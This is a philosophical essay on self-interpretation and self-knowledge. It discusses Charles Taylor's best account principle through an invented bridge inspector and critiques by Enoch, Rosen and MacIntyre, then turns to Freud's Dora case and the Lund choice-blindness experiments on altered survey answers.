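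Ruth, an invented example, is one of these people. She inspects bridges, and she thinks values are only preferences that evolution and upbringing have given us. In her view, when people call something wrong, they mistake their own dislike for a feature of the thing they dislike. Last year her colleague Daniel refused to certify a bridge he considered unsafe, and the firm dismissed him. Ruth told her husband that Daniel was the only brave person in the building, and that he had kept his dignity by not pleading for his job. The firm offered her his post, but she turned it down because taking it would have been a betrayal. She is still ashamed of a report she signed two years before that without climbing down to look at the bridge's bearings. Nothing happened to the bridge, and nobody else knows she skipped the check.

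Ruth needn't be a hypocrite, since she can say that she was only expressing preferences. Taylor's argument is that she could not explain herself, or decide anything, if she really thought of her values in that way. It has five steps:

1. People need certain terms both to explain what they do and to decide what to do. Ruth needs "brave", "betrayal" and "dignity".
2. Some of these terms survive critical reflection. People look for errors in how they use a term, and for another term that would do the same work better, and they still can't do without it.
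3. The absence of these terms from physics is no reason to reject them, because physicists set out to describe the world without mentioning what things mean to people.
4. In human affairs, we have no better measure of what is real than the terms that survive.
5. So courage and betrayal are real, although they would not exist if human beings didn't.

### Trying to do without "brave"

We can test the second step by looking for a neutral substitute. Suppose Ruth replaces "brave" with "willing to run risks that most people avoid". That description also fits a contractor who drives home drunk, and she doesn't admire him. She could add that Daniel took his risk for something she likes, but if he had risked his job to get her a better parking space, she would have liked the space without thinking him brave. She has to say that what he did was worth the risk, which is again an evaluation.

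Taylor contrasts such judgements with nausea. A nauseating smell is one that makes people feel sick, and nobody can argue that it doesn't deserve this reaction or that the reaction is inconsistent. But Ruth can wonder whether Daniel deserved her admiration, and her husband could accuse her of inconsistency if she admired him and despised a woman who had done exactly the same.

Ruth might reply that she needs these words only for living, and that a psychologist could explain her behaviour without them. Taylor answers, in a phrase Meijer quotes, that what we need to explain is "people living their lives". An explanation that leaves out what Ruth thought was wrong with the offer explains something other than her refusal. Taylor seems right about why she refused the post. He is less convincing about why human beings came to admire people like Daniel, since a biologist could explain that without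 admiring anyone.

*Self-Understanding and Self-Interpretation*, an essay on Socrates and Taylor, gives an ancient precedent for the third step. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates, in prison awaiting execution, complains that the philosopher Anaxagoras promised to explain everything by Mind and then mentioned only material causes. Socrates compares this to explaining why he is sitting in prison by describing his bones and sinews, without mentioning that he thought it better to stay than to escape. Taylor adds that scientists since the seventeenth century have made progress by leaving out what things mean to us. We should therefore expect not to find courage in physics whether or not it is real, so its absence there is no evidence against its reality.

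This answers only one reason for doubt. Ghosts are also absent from physics, but people have other grounds for not believing in them. Ruth's scepticism rests on evolution and upbringing, which might explain why she admires courage even if courage weren't admirable. Taylor therefore relies heavily on his fourth step, the claim that the sceptic has no good grounds for her view if moral experience doesn't support it.

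### Enoch on deliberation

The philosopher David Enoch makes a similar argument more precisely in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), where he considers only deliberation. One of his examples is a law student who wonders whether to give up law for philosophy. She is trying to find the choice that makes most sense, not to predict what she will do or just pick, as a shopper picks one of several identical boxes of cereal.

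Enoch's first premise is that we are justified in believing that something exists if it is indispensable to a project we can't rationally opt out of. Something is indispensable to a project, in his sense, if the project would lose what made it worth engaging in without it. He argues that deliberation is a project we can't rationally opt out of, and that irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to it. These are truths about what there is reason to do that we can't restate as facts about what people want or how the world happens to be. He concludes that we are justified in believing that there are such truths. His argument is modelled on one about mathematics, which holds that we should believe in numbers because they are indispensable to science.

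Ruth could object that when she considered Daniel's post, she was only finding out which of her desires was strongest. Enoch would answer that she was asking which of them ought to win. A more cautious sceptic could accept this and add that the desire that ought to win is the one that best fits Ruth's other settled preferences. It is harder to show that this sceptic's deliberation would be pointless, so Enoch's claim that the truths must be irreducible looks more vulnerable than his claim that people can't stop deliberating.

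Ruth would also learn less about herself from his argument than from Taylor's, even if his succeeded. It could be irreducibly true that she had most reason to refuse the post without "betrayal" being the right word for what she refused to do. Taylor's argument is about words like "betrayal", so its conclusion is more relevant to self-interpretation.

### Could an indispensable belief be an illusion?

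A belief we can't do without may still be false. When Ruth was deciding about the post, she had to think of both answers as open to her. Perhaps her upbringing had already settled that she would refuse, but she couldn't have deliberated while believing that.

Enoch has a good reply. We usually believe the best explanation of what we observe, but we can't prove that good explanations tend to be true without relying on other explanations. He suggests that we are entitled to trust good explanations because explaining things, like deliberating, is a project we can't give up. If indispensability justifies belief there, it should do so for deliberation too, which makes it harder for the sceptic to treat deliberation as a special case. Still, a bad explanation of how a bridge carries its load may lead to a collapse, and it is hard to think of anything comparable that would happen if there were no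 irreducibly normative truths.

Taylor's later writings don't close this gap. Meijer quotes a 2011 paper in which Taylor argues that strong evaluations lay claim to "truth, reality, or objective rightness". The philosopher John Mackie agreed that moral judgements involve such claims, but thought they were all false. Taylor points out that if Mackie's error theory were right, all our talk of what deserves admiration would be an illusion. That would be a heavy loss, but it doesn't show that Mackie was wrong.

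Ruth also has a less drastic option. *The Many Moral Realisms* (2014) reports that Simon Blackburn, who thinks of values as projections, sees the main challenge for views like his as showing that ordinary moral talk is neither "fraudulent" nor "diseased". If it is neither, Ruth can call Daniel brave with a clear conscience. Richard Rorty similarly praises people who recognised that their consciences were a product of chance and remained faithful to them. In *The Contingency of Community*, published in the London Review of Books, he takes up the political philosopher Michael Sandel's question of why anyone should stand by her convictions unflinchingly if they are only relatively valid. Ruth could answer that she also speaks English by chance, and it is no less her language. But then she can't keep saying that her values are *only* preferences, because she doesn't treat her admiration for Daniel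 as she treats her liking for tea.

Taylor may also overestimate how much people can't do without. Reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books in 1990, Bernard Williams agreed that we can't regard our moral outlook as something we invented, unless it has already lost its hold on us. But he objected that Taylor moves within a few pages from the need to rank some things above others to a sense of something "incomparably higher". Williams pointed out that many people have lived without that sense and cared deeply about finite things. He also argued that if there is nothing higher to aspire to, the aspiration can't be what it seems and needs a different kind of explanation. So we have to test each term separately, since Ruth can't explain herself without the term "courage" but has so far managed without "the infinite".

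The possibility of illusion therefore does not refute the first three steps. But it seriously weakens the inference to reality, because the principle gives Ruth a reason to believe that courage exists without proving that it does.

### Rosen's non-realism

Rosen makes a different criticism in *Must We Return to Moral Realism?* (1991). He shares Taylor's dislike of the sceptic's starting point, agreeing that philosophers have no good reason to equate what is real with what physics describes, but he denies that this leads to moral realism. Taylor himself says that values depend on human existence and that moral reasoning has no test beyond what we can come to accept as the best interpretation of our experience. He also doesn't assume that every moral debate has a determinate answer. Rosen argues that a reasonable non-realist accepts all of this, so the dispute seems merely verbal.

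Rosen thinks values are social. That doesn't make them a matter of personal choice, since "no one has ever decided to love their children". Each person's values seem necessary to her, although from a wider point of view they are conventions. Rosen sees no reason why getting our values from society should be more disturbing than getting them from nature or God. He compares his position with Kant's view that we know objects only as they appear to us, which Kant meant as a defence of our ordinary knowledge of them.

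Some disagreement remains between Taylor and Rosen. If everyone in Ruth's profession came to regard Daniel's refusal as mere stubbornness, Taylor would say they had all stopped seeing something that was still there. Rosen could also call them mistaken, but only by appealing to other values in their society, such as concern for the people who use the bridges. If those values also disappeared, it isn't clear what he could appeal to.

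Readers disagree about which side of this line Taylor is on. *Strong Evaluations* classifies his position as a form of ethical realism, whereas Burleigh (2025) argues in *Ethics in a Realistic Spirit* that it moves beyond the opposition between realism and anti-realism. Burleigh also notes that the reductive naturalists Taylor hoped to engage never responded. Rosen's criticism does not affect Taylor's case against the authority of physics, but it shows that Taylor's conclusion about reality is much more modest than it sounds.

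### Two accounts of Ruth's work

This dispute matters less to the puzzle about self-interpretation than one might expect. Even if the value of courage were fully real, Ruth could be wrong to say that she cares about it. And if all values were projections, a woman who projects value onto safe bridges would still differ from one who projects it onto prizes. So using the best account principle to defend values in general is different from using it to rank rival accounts of one person. The puzzle needs the second use, which doesn't depend on the first.

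For her first ten years in the job, Ruth said she worked long hours because she was competitive and wanted to be the best engineer in the firm. She now says the reason is that people drive over bridges without thinking about them, so somebody has to have thought about them first. She adds that prizes never mattered to her.

The competitive account explains well why Ruth worked hardest in the months before promotions, and why she was bitter for weeks when a younger engineer won an award she had expected. Her bitterness would make no sense if she cared only about safety.

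But a few days after she signed the careless report, she drove back to the bridge on a Saturday, climbed down to the bearings, found them sound and told nobody. We would expect this if she cared about safety. Someone who favours the competitive account can say that she wanted to be the best in her own eyes, but if wanting to win covers both what she does for an audience and what she does in secret, it no longer explains much about either. The competitive account also doesn't help her make decisions. When she wonders whether to spend another hour on a joint, nobody is likely to notice either way, so her wish to win doesn't give her an answer, and she asks instead whether the joint will hold.

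A good account should also explain why she used to believe something else. If she has cared about safety all along, her earlier opinion is easy to understand. Her colleagues talked about work as a contest, careful work won promotions, and talk of duty would have sounded pompous. For years, nothing happened to make her distinguish the two motives. Her husband, however, has a rival explanation, which is that she lost the award and finds it comforting to think she never cared about such things.

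MacIntyre (1994), in *Critical Remarks on The Sources of the Self by Charles Taylor*, observes that realists should be grateful for explanations like the husband's. Subjectivists and projectivists describe how judgements about what is good go wrong, and any plausible realist has to admit that many do. MacIntyre complains that Taylor gives no criteria for telling when such an explanation applies. In Ruth's case, we can use the order of events. She went back to the bridge more than a year before she lost the award, so she couldn't have been consoling herself for losing it. Her husband may be right about why she now says that prizes never mattered, but his explanation doesn't account for what she did on the Saturday.

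The account that explains the most is that she cares about the people on the bridges and is also vain about her work. It is better than both her earlier account and the one she accepts now. We can therefore find out that her sincere opinion of herself is inaccurate from facts about her that this opinion did not produce and can't easily explain. We don't need to compare it with a value that her interpretations have never influenced.

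### Accounts that nobody has thought of

An account can only be the best of those that someone has been able to formulate. If Ruth had grown up with people who explained everything by money, status and fun, the best explanation anyone could give of her long hours might have been that she wanted to win.

Taylor accepts part of this, since he claims only to find the best account so far. But the words available to a person also depend on whom she talks to. *Challenging Taylor's Ontology of Common Sense* objects that he idealises a community as having a single common sense. Ruth's colleagues talk about careers, while her grandfather, a railway signalman, used to talk about having other people's lives in his hands. She may have needed his words to see what she was doing that Saturday, and she had heard them partly by luck.

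So we can't infer that an account is true just because it is the best one available. We can be more confident in a comparison between two accounts. The competitive account leaves the Saturday unexplained, and suggesting a third account won't change that. But a third account could show that we have misunderstood the Saturday itself, and then we would have to compare the first two again.

### When two accounts tie

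MacIntyre's main objection is that there are "just too many rival ways in which sense can be made out of lives". He wonders whether Taylor would choose among them by how well a person's claims about goods cohere. If so, he wonders how this would fit with Taylor's realism, since a coherent set of beliefs can be false.

Some apparent ties are easy to resolve. Ruth's vanity and her concern for safety looked like rivals only because she assumed one motive must explain everything. But suppose somebody suggests that she is driven less by concern for the people on the bridges than by dread of being blamed if one collapses. This explains the Saturday and the long hours equally well, and it also fits her lasting shame about the report, which she would have had to answer for.

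The two accounts have different implications. Suppose Ruth retires, another inspector takes over her bridges, and a year later she notices a crack while driving past one of them. If she had only dreaded the blame, she should be relieved that the bridge is no longer her responsibility. If she cares about the people on it, she will stop and ring the inspector. She may never see such a crack, but there could still be a fact about what she would do if she did. In that case one account is more accurate than the other, and they are tied only because nobody has the evidence to tell which.

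The tie is more serious if believing that she fears blame would lead her to drive on, and believing that she looks after people would lead her to ring. Believing either account would then make it true, as could happen with the woman who visits her father on Sundays. Here MacIntyre's objection succeeds, and we can't use the best account principle to choose between the two. But we can still use it to rule out the competitive account, which is worse than both.

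Taylor believes that people often have to choose between genuine goods, and MacIntyre has a related worry about what could make such a choice rational. Without an answer, he thinks, Taylor's modern self looks very much like Sartre's. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the best account to decide what Ruth should do, but less of one if we only want to know what she values, since she can value both goods.

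### Living by an account

Suppose Ruth is forty-five when she faces this tie, and she comes to believe that she cares about the people on the bridges. Over the next fifteen years she trains apprentices, campaigns for a larger inspection budget and gives evidence to an inquiry that costs her firm a contract. At sixty, she can think of forty occasions when she acted out of concern for the public, thirty-four of them after she accepted this account. If she had accepted the other account, she might have spent those years photographing every joint and keeping copies of her emails, and it would now seem just as obvious to her that she had feared blame.

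All forty occasions are evidence of what she values at sixty. It would be odd to disregard the last thirty-four merely because her opinion of herself helped bring them about. But only the first six bear on whether she was right at forty-five, and fear of blame explains those six equally well. So this objection damages the principle only as a test of what she valued at forty-five, not as a test of what she values at sixty.

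A further difficulty is that a person may be unable to do without an account for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. Ruth may need hers because nothing else explains how she works, or because without it she would have to think that she had sacrificed a good deal for an exaggerated idea of herself. Both needs can feel the same to her, but only the first is evidence that the account is right.

Taylor says that a person isn't necessarily the best authority on her own moral outlook, "at least not at the outset". Renahan (2013), in *From Authenticity to Accountability*, thinks Taylor still relies too much on an agent who reads herself with something like clairvoyance, and wants to make the best account answerable to other people. That would help here, because Ruth's apprentices could try to explain how she works without assuming that she cares about the public. If they can't do it either, her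 own need for that assumption is less suspect, since they would lose very little by thinking worse of her.

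## Freud and Dora: does assent show that a description is right?

Ruth's apprentices would be testing her own description of herself. Often, though, somebody else supplies the description and the person only says whether it is right. Pete, for instance, came to see himself much as his parents had described him to a social worker. People tend to treat such agreement as settling the matter, since nobody seems better placed to judge than the person described. Sigmund Freud's treatment of an eighteen-year-old he called Dora is a hard case for this idea, because he told her what her desires were, and for most of the treatment she said he was wrong.

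### What the case history reports

In *Fragment of an analysis of a case of hysteria*, Freud (1905) describes his treatment of Dora, which lasted no more than three months. Dora had a nervous cough, often lost her voice, and had written a farewell letter to her parents. Her father made her come. Freud wrote down the wording of two dreams straight after the sessions in which she told them, but he wrote the rest from memory after the treatment ended. We therefore know what Dora said mainly through Freud, who disagreed with her.

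Dora's family was close to a married couple, Herr and Frau K. Dora told Freud that when she was fourteen, Herr K. arranged to be alone with her at his place of business, seized her and kissed her. She felt violent disgust and ran out into the street. About two years later he made her a proposal on a walk beside a lake, and she slapped his face. When her family confronted him, he denied it and suggested that she had read too many books about sex and imagined the scene. Her father told Freud that he also thought she had imagined it. Dora was sure that her father was having an affair with Frau K. In her bitter moods, she believed he had handed her over to Herr K. in return for Herr K.'s tolerating the affair, though Freud reports that at other times she knew this was an exaggeration.

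Freud believed Dora about the lake and the affair, and he did not try to talk her out of her suspicions, as her father had hoped. But he disagreed with her about what she felt. He concluded that she had been in love with Herr K. for years. His evidence was that she had been almost a mother to the K.s' children, had long made the affair easier by asking no questions, and had lost her voice for about as long as Herr K.'s business trips lasted. When the later attacks no longer coincided with his absences, Freud supposed that she had needed to disguise the pattern. He thought a healthy girl would have found Herr K.'s kiss exciting, adding in a footnote that Herr K. was still young and good-looking, and he took her disgust as a sign of hysteria.

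Dora did not agree that she loved Herr K., although she mentioned that a cousin had once told her she was wild about him. Later, after Freud had gathered more evidence, she conceded that she might once have loved him, but not since the lake. Freud did not accept this either. He held that an inquirer must not "rest content with the first 'no' that crosses his path", and that a patient's first denial mainly shows how strongly she is repressing the thought. He records that she no longer disputed that she still loved Herr K. after he had interpreted her second dream as proof of it. In the last session he told her that she had hoped Herr K. would divorce his wife and marry her. She listened without her usual objections, said a warm goodbye and never resumed the treatment.

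Freud called Dora's decision to end the treatment "an unmistakable act of vengeance" and wrote that it was unexpected. Yet while they were discussing her first dream, he had told her that she had already decided to stop.

Dora visited Freud once more, fifteen months later. By then she had told Frau K. that she knew about the affair, and Frau K. had not denied it. Herr K. had admitted what happened at the lake. The people involved had thus confirmed Dora's account of events, but Freud's claim about her love was supported only by his own interpretation and her eventual silence.

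### What later readers make of it

The critic Steven Marcus (1974) quotes Freud asking why a girl in love refused Herr K. so brutally, and how she could have felt insulted by a proposal that was neither tactless nor offensive. Marcus wonders whether the slap was brutal at all, and considers the other questions rhetorical. Freud's questions assume what he was trying to show. If Dora did not love Herr K., her refusal needs no special explanation, and if a girl of fourteen can simply find it disgusting when a family friend grabs her, her disgust is not a symptom.

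Other critics, mentioned in Gatlin's *Dora*, object to the treatment itself, which they regard as a coercive way for a male doctor to assert power over a female patient. Freud himself, in a passage displayed by the Library of Congress' *Fragment of a Case of Hysteria*, admits that he failed to master the transference in time. Transference is his term for a patient redirecting onto the analyst the feelings she first had about someone else. He thought Dora had put him in her father's place.

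Freud also changed his mind about what Dora wanted. In a long footnote on the second dream, he traces many of its details to a "deep-rooted homosexual love for Frau K." If he was right, the description that Dora had finally stopped disputing was at best incomplete, because it left out the most important part. Her silence was therefore weak evidence that the description was right. She may have been persuaded, but she may equally have been tired of arguing or have already decided to leave.

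### Heads I win, tails you lose

Suggestion here means coming to believe something because of one's relationship with the person who proposes it, whether or not it is true. It makes a patient's agreement weaker evidence, much as feelings that agree with a belief are weaker evidence for it when the person has held the belief for years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an interpretation is as likely to be right as wrong, and that a patient who admires her analyst accepts it 90% of the time if it is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. Her yes then raises the probability that it is right only to about 53%, while a no would be stronger evidence, lowering it to about 33%.

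An analyst can reply that these figures ignore repression, which makes patients deny things that are true of them. He can change the figures to allow for this. If patients deny right interpretations exactly as often as wrong ones, neither answer is evidence about the interpretation. If they deny right interpretations more often than wrong ones, a no supports the interpretation and a yes counts against it. The two answers can't both support it, because its probability after a yes and its probability after a no, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average out to its probability before the patient answered.

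Freud's *Constructions in Analysis* (1937) opens with a well-known man of science who had accused analysts of treating their patients on the principle of "Heads I win, tails you lose". Freud had already given one answer to this complaint, one that made the patient's opinion almost irrelevant.

### The argument from lasting cures

In lectures published in 1917, Freud conceded to his critics that analysis also works by suggestion, and even that a patient's relationship with the analyst, not her intellectual insight, decides whether she overcomes her resistance. But he thought suggestion had limits. An analyst can easily persuade a patient of a mistaken theory, as a teacher can persuade a pupil, but this affects only her intellect and leaves her illness as it was. Her conflicts are resolved only if what the analyst tells her to look for corresponds to something that really exists in her. Freud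 added that analysts distrust early improvements, and that before the treatment ends they dissolve the transference on which suggestion depends.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum named this the tally argument in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), because in one English translation the analyst's ideas have to "tally" with what is real in the patient. He reconstructed it from two premises:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give a patient correct insight into the unconscious causes of her neurosis.
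2. She can't be lastingly cured without such insight.

If both premises are true and analysts do produce lasting cures, the patients they have cured must have received correct interpretations. The reasoning is valid, and it would give analysts a test that doesn't depend on anyone's assent. Grünbaum admired the argument for that reason, but he rejected the second premise. People recover from neuroses without treatment, as Freud later acknowledged, and under therapists who offer quite different explanations. *The “Tally Argument” and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* (online 2022) summarizes the classic charge that if we can explain the successes without mentioning repression or insight, they don't support the claim that repressed desires caused the illness.

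*Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?* (online 2022) criticizes Grünbaum's admiration, replying that the tally argument would make modern evangelists equally sophisticated. An evangelist can say that only his preaching reveals people's true sins and that only those who face their true sins find lasting peace. If some of his converts are still at peace ten years later, he can conclude by the same reasoning that he was right about their sins.

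Even if we accepted the argument, it would not help Freud with Dora. He never discussed the transference with her, let alone dissolved it, and he did not claim to have cured her. She told him on her last visit that she had begun to feel much better some weeks after she left treatment.

In the lectures, Freud also distinguished the patient's original illness from the new one, centred on the analyst, that it develops into during treatment. His critics could have used this distinction. A patient may recover by working through her feelings about the analyst as a father, but it doesn't follow that an attachment to her father originally made her ill. So for Freud, the interpretation of her illness has to match wishes and memories she had before the analyst said anything. Treatment can change her later feelings and even create new ones, but it can't change what those earlier wishes were. Grünbaum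 agrees that the interpretation has to match what was there before treatment, and denies only that analysts can establish this from what happens in their consulting rooms.

### Yes and no in 1937

In *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud discusses how a patient responds to a "construction", the analyst's account of some forgotten part of her early life. He argues that her agreement has little value by itself, since she may agree merely to avoid a more painful discovery. It becomes valuable only if she then recalls new memories that complete and extend the construction. Her disagreement isn't decisive either. It may express resistance, but it may also be justified, and often it shows only that the construction is incomplete.

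He therefore looked for indirect confirmation, meaning something the patient says or does without intending it as an answer. One patient kept mentioning the surname Jauner, and Freud suggested that he meant *Gauner*, the German for a swindler. The man wanted to object that this seemed too *gewagt*, or far-fetched, but said "jewagt", making the same substitution of j for g that he was denying.

This is an improvement on how Freud had treated Dora. He now claims that an analyst doesn't insist on agreement or argue with a patient who refuses it. By this later standard, Dora's unprompted remark about her cousin was better evidence than anything she conceded after weeks of argument. It was still weak evidence, because an honest person who denies being in love may well mention that somebody once thought they were.

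Grünbaum objects that suggestion can also influence the indirect signs. A patient soon notices which memories interest her analyst, and she may produce more of them without meaning to deceive him. The slip about *gewagt* is less open to this objection than a new memory would be, but a patient makes many slips, and the analyst chooses which ones to discuss. To count these slips as evidence, he would need to know how often similar ones follow wrong interpretations.

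### Taking up an interpretation

In *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the patient a larger part in confirming interpretations. *Psychoanalysis and the Methodology of Critique* reports that he defined psychoanalysis as a science of "methodical self-reflection" that recovers aspects of the self from which a person has become alienated. According to Habermas, an analyst's hypothesis, unlike an engineer's hypothesis about a bridge, is confirmed only when the patient can use it to tell her own story and go on with her life. He didn't think her saying yes was enough, because he accepted Freud's point that a single answer proves nothing.

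On this view, the interpretation has to match something in how the patient became who she is, and if she accepts it, it changes what it describes. Her symptom had depended on a wish that she could not acknowledge. When she acknowledges it, Habermas says, reflection overcomes the causal connection between the wish and the symptom. Grünbaum objected that this confuses removing a cause with abolishing its connection to its effect. Someone allergic to birch pollen may stop sneezing after he moves away from birch trees, but the pollen would still make him sneeze if he encountered it again. Grünbaum also saw no reason to give a patient special authority about what causes her cough.

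Both objections seem right about coughs. But a patient has a larger role when the question is what she wants or values, because her conclusion can help form the want or value. Habermas's test is better at showing that a description is unconfirmed than at showing that it is true. Dora could not use Freud's description to go on with her life, so by this test it was unconfirmed. If she had accepted it and built a contented life around it, it might still have been false about the girl by the lake. Nora, too, could tell a fluent story about herself once she believed that she had never cared for her friends.

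### Two kinds of truth about a life

The American psychoanalyst Donald Spence (1982) tried to separate these questions in *Narrative Truth and Historical Truth*. He uses "historical truth" for agreement with what happened. An account has "narrative truth" if it captures an experience to our satisfaction because its pieces fit together without awkward gaps. He thought that analysts can rarely establish historical truth and often mistake narrative truth for it. An interpretation may help a patient by giving shape to her life even if nothing in her past matches it.

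Whether Dora loved Herr K. before he approached her at the lake is a question of historical truth, and no interpretation she heard in 1900 could change the answer. Freud's story has a good deal of narrative truth, since it connects her cough, the children, the slap and both dreams. But narrative truth depends partly on how an account strikes those who hear it, and Freud's story evidently satisfied him long before it satisfied her. Dora seems to have preferred an account in which the adults around her had lied to protect their own arrangements and she wanted them to admit it. This account makes better sense of her last conversations with the K.s, and it doesn't assume a disguised love for Herr K.

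Spence's distinction explains how an interpretation can create a truth without altering the past. If a patient accepts a story and lives with it for years, it becomes part of how she understands herself, which is a new fact about her. But Sass points out that Spence never addresses what patients should be told. An untrue interpretation might work only if the patient believes it is true. If so, an analyst would spoil the effect by telling her that the story is a good one but probably didn't happen.

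Moran pointed out that accepting a self-description means believing it, so we can't avoid the question of accuracy by saying that a patient needs only narrative truth.

### When a yes counts

Dora's final silence was poor evidence partly because of how Freud obtained it. She was eighteen and in treatment on her father's orders, and Freud met her denials with more argument. Her response would have been better evidence if a doctor with no stake in the answer had told her that she might have loved Herr K., or enjoyed his attention without loving him, or stayed close to the family because of Frau K. and the children. He would also have had to tell her that all of these might be wrong, and move on when she rejected one.

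Her agreement would then have been stronger evidence, because she would have been less likely to accept a false description. If the earlier patient had accepted wrong interpretations only 20% of the time instead of 80%, her yes would have raised the probability that the interpretation was right from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.20), or about 82%. Offering rival descriptions matters as much as avoiding pressure, because a person who hears only one can compare it only with having none, and almost any account of a confusing period may seem better than that. The same precautions make sense when someone approves a chatbot's summary of her values.

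Her conduct afterwards provides a further check. If she had said that she loved Herr K. and then gone out of her way to see him, her yes would have been more credible, provided that she wasn't just living up to what the doctor had told her. Dora instead got Herr K. to admit the truth, and then told her father. Freud had noticed that nothing her father did embittered her as much as his readiness to believe she had imagined the scene. If someone had suggested that she cared about being believed, and she had agreed, her behaviour both before and after would have supported her answer.

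Even then, her agreement would not guarantee that the description was accurate. Agreeing freely would show that she believed it, but she may have believed it because nobody, including her, had thought of a better one. The role of her agreement also depends on what the description is about. If Dora had said at thirty that she once loved Herr K. a little, before the lake, this would have been fairly good evidence, but it couldn't have changed what she had felt at fifteen. If she had agreed at thirty that she valued honesty above keeping the peace in a family, her agreement would have been part of her valuing it. She could still have been wrong, for instance if she regularly kept quiet when honesty would have put her at a disadvantage.

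## Altered questionnaires: adopting a false record of one's own views

Dora knew that the description of her came from Freud, so she could treat it as his opinion. People are likely to be less guarded about a record of their own words or choices. Since 2005, psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have studied what happens when such a record is false. They secretly change a person's choice or answer, present the altered version to her as her own, and ask her to explain it. They call a failure to notice the change "choice blindness".

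In the Lund experiments, people state their views before they receive a false description of them, and in some of the experiments they state their views again afterwards. By contrast, we can only guess what Dora felt before Freud spoke, and the woman who visits her father never wrote down what she valued before she talked to her friend.

### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but three times used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% by any measure.

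Participants explained the swapped choices with as much detail, feeling and confidence as their real ones. Some reasons fitted only the wrong face, such as liking a woman's dark hair after picking a blonde. Others fitted only the original face, as when one person said he had chosen a solemn woman because she smiled. So the original choice could still influence someone's explanation even when they hadn't noticed the swap.

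Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, and one might expect them to hold their moral opinions more firmly.

### A survey that reverses its own statements

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with 160 people they met in a park. Each person rated twelve statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, for instance that protecting people's personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, for instance that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail and internet traffic should be forbidden as a way to combat crime and terrorism.

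The survey had two pages on a clipboard. On the first page, the experimenters had lightly glued a slip of paper with some of the statements over a printed set with the opposite meaning. When a participant folded this page behind the board, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page. When she turned back to the first page, her ratings were unchanged but now stood beside the opposite statements, so a 9 for forbidding surveillance had become a 9 for permitting it.

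The experimenter then asked her to read out three of her answers, two of which the trick had reversed. He summed up each one ("so you do agree that...?") to avoid misunderstandings, then asked her to explain it.

Participants immediately noticed about a third of the reversed principles and nearly half of the reversed issues. Even counting the reversals that they said only afterwards had seemed wrong, they noticed just under half of the total, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Those who noticed a reversal usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost none suspected that the questionnaire had been altered.

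The researchers checked whether people argued for the reversed position by giving transcripts to three raters who didn't know the original answers. The raters judged from each explanation how strongly the speaker agreed with the statement. Their estimates closely followed the reversed ratings, so a person whose mild disagreement had been changed to mild agreement tended to argue mildly in favour. According to all three raters, 53% of the participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

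People with stronger views on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but they still missed nearly a third of reversals when their original rating was at either end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely than others to notice. Politically active people noticed reversals more often on the current issues than on the principles.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to a survey during a Swedish election campaign. The survey covered issues that divided the two main coalitions. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes, and the altered answers shifted how they intended to vote. An Argentine experiment, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), found no such shift in voting intentions, but people were less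 confident about altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

### What remained after a week

In the earlier political and moral surveys, the experimenters revealed the trick soon afterwards, so they couldn't tell whether the new opinions would have lasted. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues waited a week before revealing it, first with 140 people and then in a repeat experiment with 232.

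Participants used a tablet to rate twelve political proposals, such as returning control of Swedish schools from local councils to the state. They marked each rating on a line from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement) and marked how confident they were. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of these across the midpoint, to somewhere between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85. Participants could correct any answer with a "change" button, and if they hesitated, the experimenter reminded them of the button. A few minutes later they rated the same proposals on paper, mixed with new ones, and again about a week later.

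Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. On those questions, and on questions where the tablet had not altered the answer, their views stayed close to their original answers. Where participants accepted an alteration, their views moved towards it. In the combined data from both experiments, this shift was about 20 to 30 points after a few minutes and still 10 to 20 points a week later.

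Suppose a participant marks 75 for state control of schools, and the tablet shows her answer as 25. If she accepts this and then shifts by the average amount, she will mark about 50 a few minutes later and about 60 the next week. The false answer has changed her view, but it is still false of her. It was 50 points off when she saw it, about 25 a few minutes later, and about 35 after a week. In the earlier numerical model, a value moved three tenths of the way towards an accepted description. Here her view moves about half the way and then drifts partly back, which the model didn't allow.

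A vaguer description would have been accurate more often. After a few minutes, about 70% of the answers in the accepted cases were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original, compared with little more than 10% of unaltered answers. So if these people had read on the tablet only that they opposed a proposal they had supported, or the reverse, the description would have become true of most of them within minutes. A week later it would have been true in 41% of the cases in the first experiment and 47% in the second.

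### The effect of giving reasons

The experimenters asked half of the participants only to confirm the displayed answers and the other half also to explain them. Among people who accepted a false answer, the initial shift was about 30 points for those who explained it and about 20 for those who only confirmed it. After a week, the shifts were about 20 and 10 points, respectively.

Strandberg and colleagues explain this by self-perception. Like Carruthers, they think people often infer their own attitudes from what they have said and done. Someone who sees a record of her own answer has good evidence about her view, and hearing herself defend it gives her more. The inference is reasonable given what she knows, since tablets don't normally change people's answers.

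Moran's distinction between theoretical and deliberative questions suggests another explanation. A participant who only confirms the answer has formed a false belief about what she thinks. But one who looks for reasons in favour of local control of schools may find good ones and be persuaded. She would then be wrong about what she thought earlier, but not about what she thinks now. Strandberg and colleagues cite Moran when considering whether endorsing an attitude also gives people a special sense of owning it, and acknowledge that their design can't separate this from self-perception.

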